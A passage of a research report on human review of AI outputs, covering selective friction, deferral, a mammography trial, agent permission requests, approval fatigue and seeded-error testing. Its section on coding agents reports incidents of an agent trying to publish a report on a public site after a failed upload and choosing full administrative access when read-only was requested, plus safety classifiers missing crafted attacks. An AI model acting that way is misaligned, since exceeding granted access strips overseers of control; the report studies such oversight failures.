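Friction in some cases may also make people rely more on the AI in the others. In the personnel-policy experiment, people who usually had to write first seemed to use more of the AI's text when that requirement was off, though the difference was not statistically significant. An organisation that tries selective friction should therefore also measure overreliance and underreliance in the cases without friction.

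### Adapting support to trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used the reviewer's current trust in the AI to decide when to apply friction. Participants each answered 30 questions using two-step review. After each question they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

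Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor had first given a different diagnosis from the AI's, so they are not directly comparable with the overreliance and underreliance rates in other experiments.

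The software responded to low trust (below 5) with an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and to high trust (above 8) with reasons the answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, this cut overreliance when trust was high from 56% to 42%, and underreliance when trust was low from 65% to 44%. Always showing these kinds of explanation worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none.

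Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays alone. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. The benefit of the pause is compatible with both the dual-process and the cost-benefit accounts.

Each condition had only 20 or 30 participants. The support itself could also have changed people's trust ratings, so comparisons between groups at high or low trust may involve moments that don't resemble each other.

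The larger obstacle is getting the trust score. The claims reviewer rarely learns whether the model was right, and asking her to rate her trust 200 times a day would itself be friction. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier answers, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. The best estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (0.51 on new data), and none of the methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. High trust also isn't always a mistake, because a reviewer may do best by trusting a model that is much better than she is.

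### Learning which support to give

A designer can have software learn the rule for selecting cases from past decisions instead of writing it by hand. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this for a task in which people prescribed exercise, in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is a method for finding which action earns the most reward in each situation. The offline version learns from stored records, without experimenting on people as it goes.

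The researchers first had 142 people make decisions with four kinds of support, chosen at random each time. These included an explanation without a recommendation, and a recommendation that people could see on request. The software used the records to estimate the reward from each kind of support in each situation, based on factors such as the AI's uncertainty and the person's Need for Cognition. The reward was accuracy, learning (measured by later questions) or a mix of the two. The software then chose the support with the highest estimate.

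In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, those whose support the software chose to improve accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than those given any other kind of support. They also outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, which most combinations of people and AI do not. Support chosen to improve learning taught people more than support chosen to improve accuracy, but only in the first experiment and only among people low in Need for Cognition.

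The records also showed that people low in Need for Cognition seldom asked for the AI's advice when they had to request it, so for them a request button has nearly the same effect as withholding the AI.

Unlike an uncertainty score, this method can account for whether a particular kind of support helps a particular person. But it needs past cases with known correct answers, as well as the random phase, when some reviewers get support that doesn't suit them. The insurer would have to repeat this work if it replaced its model, because the old records would only cover how people responded to the old model's advice.

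### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, designers train a model to choose between giving its own answer and passing the case to a person. Over a set of past cases, training aims to make this total as small as possible:

(errors on cases the model keeps) + (the person's errors on cases it passes on) + *k* × (number of cases it passes on)

where *k* is the cost of the person's time, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The best policy is to pass on a case when the person's chance of error plus *k* is lower than the model's.

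An uncertainty score depends only on the model's chance of error, so the two methods can select different cases. If the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about a claim and the reviewer has a 45% chance, an uncertainty score sends her the claim but a deferral rule doesn't. If the model has a 10% chance of being wrong and she has a 2% chance, the deferral rule sends her the claim as long as *k* is below 8%. A deferral rule can therefore catch some errors that the model makes with high confidence. For example, it might learn from old cases that the model often misreads invoices from a certain repair firm, though it cannot learn about a fraud that has never appeared in the records.

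With selective friction, the reviewer decides every claim and always gets the model's recommendation. Learning to defer instead lets the model decide some claims alone and sends the rest to her, usually without its answer. In the first version of the queue, letting the model decide the 600 confident claims alone would save the insurer 20 hours and leave 60 wrong decisions. The reviewer leaves 69, because she catches 18 errors but changes 27 right answers to wrong ones. In the version with confident errors, the model alone would leave 140 wrong decisions and the reviewer 121.

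The rule depends on the reviewer making the same kinds of mistakes as before. She may not, because reviewing only hard claims all day is different from reviewing the mixed queue on which the insurer recorded her errors.

### Unequal rates of flagging

Sargeant and colleagues treat learning to defer as a form of selective abstention, in which the software withholds the model's prediction when the model is too uncertain. They compare this with a mild form of selective friction, in which the software always shows the prediction but adds a yellow flag when uncertainty is high. Their paper analyzes British law using two hypothetical cases, one on consumer credit and one on the risk of reoffending, so it does not report how people behaved under either design.

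One concern about selective abstention is that using the same confidence threshold for everyone can still treat groups differently. If past lending data contain few people from a minority, the model will tend to be less certain about applicants from that minority, so more of them will go to a loan officer working without the model. They may wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get, even if they are as creditworthy as applicants about whom the model is more certain.

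Sargeant and colleagues conclude that selective friction is legally safer because the officer keeps access to the prediction. They think it is more likely to pass the proportionality test in the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination law, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

Stronger friction could still burden the flagged group. If officers had the claims reviewer's error rates, and the software flagged 60% of one group's applications and 30% of another's whether the model was right or wrong, officers would overturn 8% of right recommendations in the first group and 6.5% in the second. They would also accept a smaller share of wrong recommendations in the first group, 58% compared with 64%. Whether that group gains or loses depends on how often the model is wrong about its members. An organisation can find this out only by measuring errors separately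 for each group.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

The largest field test of selective escalation is the Swedish MASAI trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but radiologists are scarce. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers.

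Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks only after reading the image themselves. This resembles two-step review, except that radiologists did not record a first answer.

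The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to two readers without AI. The results below come from that paper and the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
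|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

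With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and false alarms barely changed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain that difference, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did show what it was designed to show, that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%.

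The extra detection may owe little to the routing, because the AI also scored and marked the images of women in the AI group, while the comparison group had no AI. A trial of routing alone would give every radiologist the same scores and marks and vary only the number of readers. The 44% workload figure counts readings, not minutes, so the time saved could be larger or smaller. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

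A low score can also be wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one commercial model gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. With a newer version, the first figure rose to 93.5%, while the second barely changed, at 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. A second reader would not have found all of them, since some were probably not visible yet. Still, a model that gets better at scoring typical cancers may not get better at scoring the ones people miss.

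### Whether reviewers treat unflagged cases as safe

The main objection to selective friction is that reviewers will take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the AI is right. Some evidence supports this. Sánchez's review includes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, though these experiments were small or not randomised. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported a smaller share of the findings that the AI came close to flagging than radiologists who made their own judgement first.

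Other results point the other way. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, people who had less time for high-confidence cases agreed with the AI less on them. In the MASAI trial, radiologists knew which mammograms had low scores, and interval cancers did not detectably increase. But that result combines all the women in the trial, so better detection in high-scoring mammograms could hide more misses in low-scoring ones.

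Whether such complacency does harm depends on how well the score flags wrong recommendations. Suppose that on claims without friction the reviewer now accepts 90% of wrong recommendations and rejects only 2% of right ones. In the first version of the queue, her wrong decisions fall from 165 to 161, because most recommendations on unflagged claims are right and she rejects fewer of the right ones. In the version with confident errors, her wrong decisions rise from 185 to 199. The reviewer cannot tell which situation she is in, so she cannot know whether it is reasonable to treat unflagged claims as safe.

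Random checks are the usual way to look for errors among unflagged claims. If the insurer also adds friction to 60 of the 600 unflagged claims, chosen at random, those 60 will contain about 14 of the 140 confident errors. The reviewer would catch seven of them instead of one or two, which hardly changes the week's total.

The checks are more useful for measuring how well the score works. Suppose a senior colleague spends three hours reading the 60 files in full and finds 14 errors where the insurer expected six. The score is then probably failing, and the insurer can lower the threshold, choose a different score or apply friction to every claim until someone finds the cause. The colleague should pick the files after the reviewer has decided, so that the reviewer cannot read them more carefully than the rest.

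Random checks reveal little about rare errors. If one unflagged claim in 1,000 is wrong, 60 checks a week will turn up an error about once every 17 weeks. Seeded errors can test the reviewer's attention sooner, but they cannot measure how often the model is wrong on unflagged claims.

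## Friction in reviewing long outputs and agents' actions

So far the claims reviewer has only had to decide whether to pay or refuse a claim. Many reviewers now check a letter the AI has drafted, a change to a computer program, or the steps an AI agent wants to take. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending emails.

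Two-step review is hard to apply to long outputs and agents' actions, as it is to legal summaries, because there is no short answer to record first. Checking can also take as long as doing the work. Suppose the insurer's model writes a report on each large claim, with 40 factual statements that each have a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, 55% of the reports contain at least one error. At two minutes per statement, checking a whole report takes 80 minutes. If two statements are wrong and the reviewer checks ten at random, she has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the errors. If she checks twenty, the chance is 76%.

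Overreliance is also harder to measure in long outputs. A reviewer who corrects one of two errors in a report and then approves it has still accepted a faulty output, as has a colleague who approves it without reading it. An organisation therefore needs to measure the share of errors that reviewers find as well as the share of faulty outputs they approve.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan of the steps they will follow, along with the finished work. A plan is shorter than a draft, so questions about the plan might help reviewers find a mistake with less reading. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 214 people, who each reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a flawed step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.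 Each draft followed its plan, including any errors.

Participants saw the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were to use. They then did one of four things:

- Assumption questions (45 people): they picked a step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either from a list of options or in their own words.
- What-if questions (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
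- Both sets of questions, one after the other (59 people).
- No questions (60 people): they clicked "Proceed".

Finally, they rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether each person had noticed the planted error or wrongly found fault with a sound plan. The table gives effect sizes as Cramér's V or *r*, which both range in size from 0 (no relationship) to 1.

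| Measure | Order of the groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lowest with assumption questions, highest with what-if | Assumption v. what-if (V = 0.19) |
| Underreliance | Lowest with assumption questions, highest with none | None |
| Accuracy of feedback | Assumption, both, none, what-if | Assumption v. what-if (V = 0.12) |
| Changed their readiness rating | Assumption, both, what-if, none | Assumption v. none and v. what-if (V = 0.12 each) |
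| Overall cognitive load | No detectable difference | None |
| Mental demand of the questions | Lowest with assumption questions | Assumption v. both (*r* = 0.12) |
| Helpfulness, as rated by users | Highest with both | Both v. assumption (*r* = 0.17), both v. what-if (*r* = 0.10) |

Ghosh and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusions that assumption questions reduced overreliance most without adding to cognitive load, and that users found what-if questions more helpful. Overreliance was lower with assumption questions than with what-if questions, by at most about 19 percentage points, but not detectably lower than with no questions. Users did not find either kind of question significantly more helpful than the other. They gave the highest ratings to the combination of the two, which did not detectably reduce overreliance.

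The main comparison is also less certain than its *p*-value of 0.008 suggests. The published figures imply that the test treated 285 judgments as independent, although they came from 95 people who each made three.

A second analysis, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, appears to contradict the first. It puts accuracy at 33% with assumption questions, 42% with both, 52% with none and 58% with what-if questions, the reverse of the order in the main results. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, where the main results show lower accuracy. The researchers probably coded the outcome backwards in this analysis, so that its percentages are error rates. Accuracy would then be 67% with assumption questions and 48% with none, which would be good evidence for the questions. But the paper doesn't mention a reversal, and it gives conflicting *p*-values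 for this comparison (0.002 in one place and 0.33 in another).

Even the advantage over what-if questions has more than one explanation. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that spotting an assumption takes less effort than imagining how a change would affect the rest of the plan. However, a language model wrote the assumption options separately for each step, whereas the what-if questions came from a template. The assumption group therefore received extra information about the plan, some of which may have pointed towards the error.

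In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions did change what participants read. Five had started with the draft, and three had used the plan only for reference. Because of the questions, participants went back to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. One had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin, then noticed that the plan relied on information missing from the source. Six of the 12 preferred the assumption questions overall, and four preferred the what-if questions.

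### Evidence inside generated text

Earlier results on generated text are mixed. Ashktorab and colleagues tried three forcing designs on answers about personnel policy. None detectably reduced the harm from hallucinated drafts, though participants rarely used those drafts anyway. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Want Better GenAI Results?*, Renée Richardson Gosline, a research scientist at MIT, describes more favourable results from work with the consulting firm Accenture. People anchored on the AI's text even when they knew it might contain errors, and the right kind of friction made their work more accurate. The magazine's summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much accuracy improved or what the drawbacks were.

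One such speed bump is to highlight passages that may be wrong. This makes checking easier because the reviewer knows where to look. But she may assume that passages without a highlight are safe, which is the same weakness selective friction has with unflagged claims.

The personnel-policy participants had the source document in front of them, which is unusual. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. The chatbots invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of these answers, but gave a written web address in only 1.33%. A reviewer who reads "according to the agency's official notice" with no web address has a reason to believe the claim but no quick way to check it.

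In 28.7% of the exchanges, the user's next message asked for support or disputed the answer. This roughly indicates how often people question a chatbot when nothing forces them to. A language model classified the messages, and the records don't show whether people checked elsewhere or which answers were wrong, so the figure doesn't measure overreliance. Many of the checks that Biswas and Lin counted were requests for the chatbot itself to confirm its answer or give a source. Such requests help only if the chatbot can supply something the user can inspect.

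For long text, a designer may achieve more by attaching the relevant source passage to each statement than by adding a delay. If the claims reviewer can check a statement in 20 seconds instead of two minutes, checking a 40-statement report takes about 13 minutes instead of 80.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies show what happens to review when AI multiplies the work people have to check. Programmers submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before the change is merged into that code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of changes they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

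The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
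|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of changes that received a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that received none quadrupled.

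A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues' measures of quality did not worsen. Reverts, in which programmers undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have caught what people missed, or human comments may have prevented few serious errors to begin with. But He and colleagues caution that counting reverts misses many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, so a gradual decline remains possible.

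A company in this position has little time for friction. Its reviewers would have to comment on almost twice as many changes as they did at the end of the period to bring the share with a human comment back up to 39%. The target also gave them no reason to comment more, since it counted merged changes and a critical comment delays a merge. Under such a target, an organisation that requires comments should expect many like "looks good".

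### Permission requests and approval fatigue

Unlike a draft, an agent's work can take effect before anyone sees the finished result, so many agents stop and ask for permission before some actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

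The person who receives these requests is usually also waiting for the work, so she gains from approving them. Each request also interrupts her. On the cost-benefit account, this makes checking unattractive even if it takes only a few seconds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too. An experiment in the same report provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

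Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%, so their overreliance on these requests was 86%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with habituation, but the report doesn't say whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the lower figure may partly reflect differences between testers who got through 50 requests and those who stopped earlier.

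The same experiment tested auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI system) checks each action and blocks those it judges harmful. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had let through, so requiring a person to approve every command as well would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

These results need independent confirmation because they support a product decision that Anthropic announced in the same article. Testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. Most importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier refused in the experiment, so readers can't measure underreliance. A classifier that blocked almost everything would also catch 89% of dangerous commands. In practice, auto mode can't be that strict, since only about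 10% of sessions at one customer included a refusal.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because people chose which mode to use and another AI model graded the harm. In tests, the classifier missed 12% of attacks designed to defeat it, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

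The experiment shows how attention changed within a session, which may differ from how it changes over months of use. Users' settings give some indication of the longer term. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Too many permission requests can lead people to remove the friction entirely. A safer way to avoid the requests is a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent's commands can do little damage, but Anthropic notes that each new capability has to be configured.

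### Asking only at consequential steps

The most common proposal is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people can't approve every action when agents take long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between these points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or have another AI system help. Approval requirements can relax as the agent proves reliable.

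*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes a similar proposal. It adds that an agent can ask when it is unsure what the user wants, and that the software coordinating the agents can request human review when behaviour is unusual or costs rise. Like routing claims by stakes, these measures focus attention where an error would do the most harm.

Suppose the insurer gives the agent 40 claims a day and each claim takes 50 actions, such as opening a file or requesting an invoice. Approving all 2,000 actions at ten seconds each would take the claims reviewer about five and a half hours. If she approves only two actions per claim, the payment and the letter to the customer, she can spend just over four minutes on each action in the same time.

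Whether this prevents more harm depends on two quantities:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that reach a checkpoint × share the reviewer refuses there

When every action needs approval, the reviewer sees all the harmful ones. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the harmful actions they saw. If checkpoints cover only 80% of harmful actions, the reviewer has to refuse more than 17% of those she sees to stop more harm. Testers refused about 17% early in their sessions, so fewer requests would help only slightly if they merely kept reviewers that alert. They could help more by giving reviewers time to check each action. With four minutes, a reviewer can open the file and see whether the payment is right, which nobody can do in ten seconds.

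The first share is hard to estimate because steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm. An agent that copies a customer's file to a temporary folder, renames it and attaches it to an email may reach a checkpoint only at the last step, where the reviewer sees an attachment with an innocent name. The checkpoint should therefore show where the file came from as well as the final action.

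Relaxing the requirements for a reliable agent is also a problem if its reliability is judged from a record of approvals, because a reviewer may have approved dangerous requests. If a reviewer refuses 14% of dangerous requests, an agent that has made 50 of them will have only about seven refusals in its log. The organisation would have to measure reliability another way, such as by examining a sample of the agent's completed actions. Neither document reports a test comparing approval at checkpoints with approval of every action.

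### Reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out

Reviewers can also approve an agent's plan before work begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, so they evidently don't just click through plans. However, a plan gives users more to object to, and many rejections may reflect preferences or a change of mind rather than an error, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how much more vigilant people are when reviewing plans.

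Early review can also save time. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read, the finished work takes 20 minutes to review, and 30% of plans contain a flaw that would make the work useless. If the reviewer notices the flaw in the plan half of the time, she spends two minutes reading each plan and avoids an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 minutes of later review. If she notices it only a quarter of the time, she avoids an average of 1.5 minutes, which is less than she spends reading the plan.

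The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't test this arrangement, because participants saw the finished draft along with the plan. A direct test would randomly assign some people to approve the plan before the AI starts and others to review only the result, then compare the errors left in the final work and the total time.

A plan also can't include what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one incident Anthropic describes, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject a plan to put the report on the internal drive. In another incident, a request for read-only access to billing information led the agent to choose a role with full administrative control. The error was in the choice of role, which a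 plan might well have left out.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Approving a plan can therefore make a reviewer less watchful later. Software could reduce this risk by comparing the agent's actions with the approved plan and stopping the agent if they diverge.

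### Stating what an approval rests on

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities reviewers need. People who mainly approve an agent's work get less practice at the task and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least prepared to intervene when they most need to. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

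Several of their proposed designs, such as having reviewers record a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, were tested on simpler decisions in earlier experiments. For agents, they add "reasoning probes", questions that appear at high-stakes moments. Examples include "what assumption does this approval rest on?" and a question about what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.

Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a database, and the reviewer, when asked what she is assuming, answers that it is the test copy. She can check this in a few seconds by opening the settings, and if she finds the live database, she refuses. An ordinary request to confirm the deletion would not have prompted her to name a fact to check. The question works less well when the reviewer doesn't know what her approval depends on. A claims reviewer with no knowledge of databases might answer that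 the agent knows what it is doing, which accurately describes her reasoning but doesn't help her check the request.

Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment with these probes. The closest evidence is the experiment on plans, where assumption questions worked better than what-if questions but not clearly better than no questions. Those questions also concerned the AI's assumptions, while these probes concern the reviewer's own. A fair test would plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and compare the probes with a plain delay of the same length, since any benefit might come from the pause alone. It would also count refusals of safe requests, because if only approvals require an answer, the extra effort pushes people towards refusing, just as requiring written reasons for overrides pushes them towards accepting.

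The proposal depends on limiting probes to high-stakes moments. If every request came with a probe, a programmer who receives 100 requests a day and takes 20 seconds to answer each probe would spend 33 minutes a day on them, and would probably be giving a stock answer by the end of the week.

For lower-stakes work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The reviewer can see how the actions relate, so she might notice that an agent has updated a customer's address in one record but not in another. Batch review suits actions the organisation can undo, because they have already happened by the time she sees them. Batches also need a size limit, because 600 changes at once would recreate the problem of the 40-statement report, and the reviewer is likely to approve most of them unread.

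## Checking that review is real, and what the law requires

A review log usually holds only a name, a time and a decision, so when a reviewer approves 600 changes in one batch, the log looks the same whether she read all of them or none. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most American health plans can show that someone looked at a claim, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation that person saw. Her article comes from a software vendor, CureIS Healthcare, and gives no figures for this. But without a record of what the reviewer saw, nobody can later judge whether an approval was reasonable.

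### Review times and the Cigna case

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed claim denials in batches, after software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a diagnosis on Cigna's list. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, whereas spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours.

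Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and doesn't deny anyone care because the check happens after treatment. It has also described the software as simple code matching, not AI.

Even if all of that is true, no doctor can have considered each patient's case in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to what the software had already decided. The denials could still have been correct, since a list of codes may give the right answer on most claims.

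A very short review time can prove that nobody read the file. A long one doesn't prove the opposite, because a reviewer can leave the file open while she answers email, and she will if her manager sets a minimum time. Checking whether her time varies with the case is more informative. If she spends 40 seconds on both a two-page claim and a 30-page one, she is probably not reading either in full.

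### Override rates and blind re-review

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject. In the terms of the accuracy formula, where *a* is the AI's accuracy:

override rate = *a* × underreliance + (1 − *a*) × (1 − overreliance)

Two groups of reviewers can have the same override rate but very different levels of overreliance, meaning the share of the model's errors that they accept. Suppose reviewers at two insurers each overturn 2% of recommendations. At the first, the model is right on 98% of claims, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors and overturn 0.4% of its right answers. At the second, the model is right on 80% of claims, and reviewers catch 8% of its errors and overturn 0.5% of its right answers. Overreliance is 20% at the first insurer and 92% at the second.

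A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. Setting a target for the rate would do harm, because a reviewer can meet a quota by overturning claims at random. If the model is right on 80% of claims, four in five of those overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In blind re-review, a colleague decides a sample of cases again without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. This can expose kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. But the colleague also makes mistakes, so agreement between the two is a weak measure of the first reviewer's accuracy. Suppose she is right on 75% of claims and her mistakes are independent of his. If he confirms every AI answer and so is right on 80% of claims, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of them. If he reviews carefully and is right on 90%, they will agree on 70%. His ten-point improvement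 raises agreement by only five points, and the insurer would need about 1,400 re-reviewed claims from each kind of review to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The insurer can learn more from fewer claims by sending each disagreement to a senior colleague who takes as long as she needs to establish the right answer. This would still miss claims on which both reviewers made the same mistake, such as accepting a forged invoice.

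### Threat image projection

A seeded error avoids relying on a colleague who may be wrong, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. Airports have used seeded errors for more than 20 years. Real bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that a screener who would miss every one could work for years before anyone found out. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the American aviation regulator would soon introduce threat image projection (TIP) to keep screeners alert and record their responses.

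Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how the system works:

1. The software selects between 1% and 4% of bags and projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item into the picture of the real bag.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. The system immediately tells her whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the same bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.
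4. If she lets a fictional threat through, the system records a miss and tells her.

The main measure is the hit rate, the share of fictional threats that a screener detects. The system is also meant to improve screeners' work by giving them feedback they would otherwise almost never receive, and by showing them threats more often, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

Buser and colleagues tested whether the hit rate is a good measure of a screener's ability. They compared 728 screeners' hit rates on 1.2 million fictional threats, shown over four years at a European airport, with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding them, which would raise a 79% chance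 to about 85%.

TIP scores help predict which screeners will find real threats, but they overstate how many those screeners will find. Screeners had higher hit rates on TIP than in the covert tests, so an airport can't assume that a screener who catches 90% of fictional threats will catch 90% of real ones. An insurer should expect the same gap if its seeded errors are easier to spot than the model's own errors.

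Seeded errors can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes an analysis of TIP data in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It dropped by about 2% at first, then fell faster. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

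TIP doesn't measure individual screeners' false alarms. The machines at the airport counted only the total number of rejected bags, many of which contained something like an oversized bottle of liquid. A screener who stopped every bag would have a perfect hit rate. An organisation testing AI review should plant known correct outputs among the known wrong ones to measure underreliance as well.

### How many seeded errors are enough

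Suppose the insurer plants 20 wrong recommendations in a reviewer's queue and she catches 16, a detection rate of 80%. The 95% Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples than adding and subtracting two standard errors, runs from 58% to 92%. The test therefore can't distinguish a reviewer who misses two errors in five from one who misses one in twelve.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
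|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

A pass mark of 16 out of 20 would treat many reviewers unfairly. Someone who really catches 80% of errors would fail 37% of the time, and someone who catches 70% would pass 24% of the time.

Psychologists describe the same problem as one of reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they cite a recommended minimum of 0.8. Reliability rises with the length of a test according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

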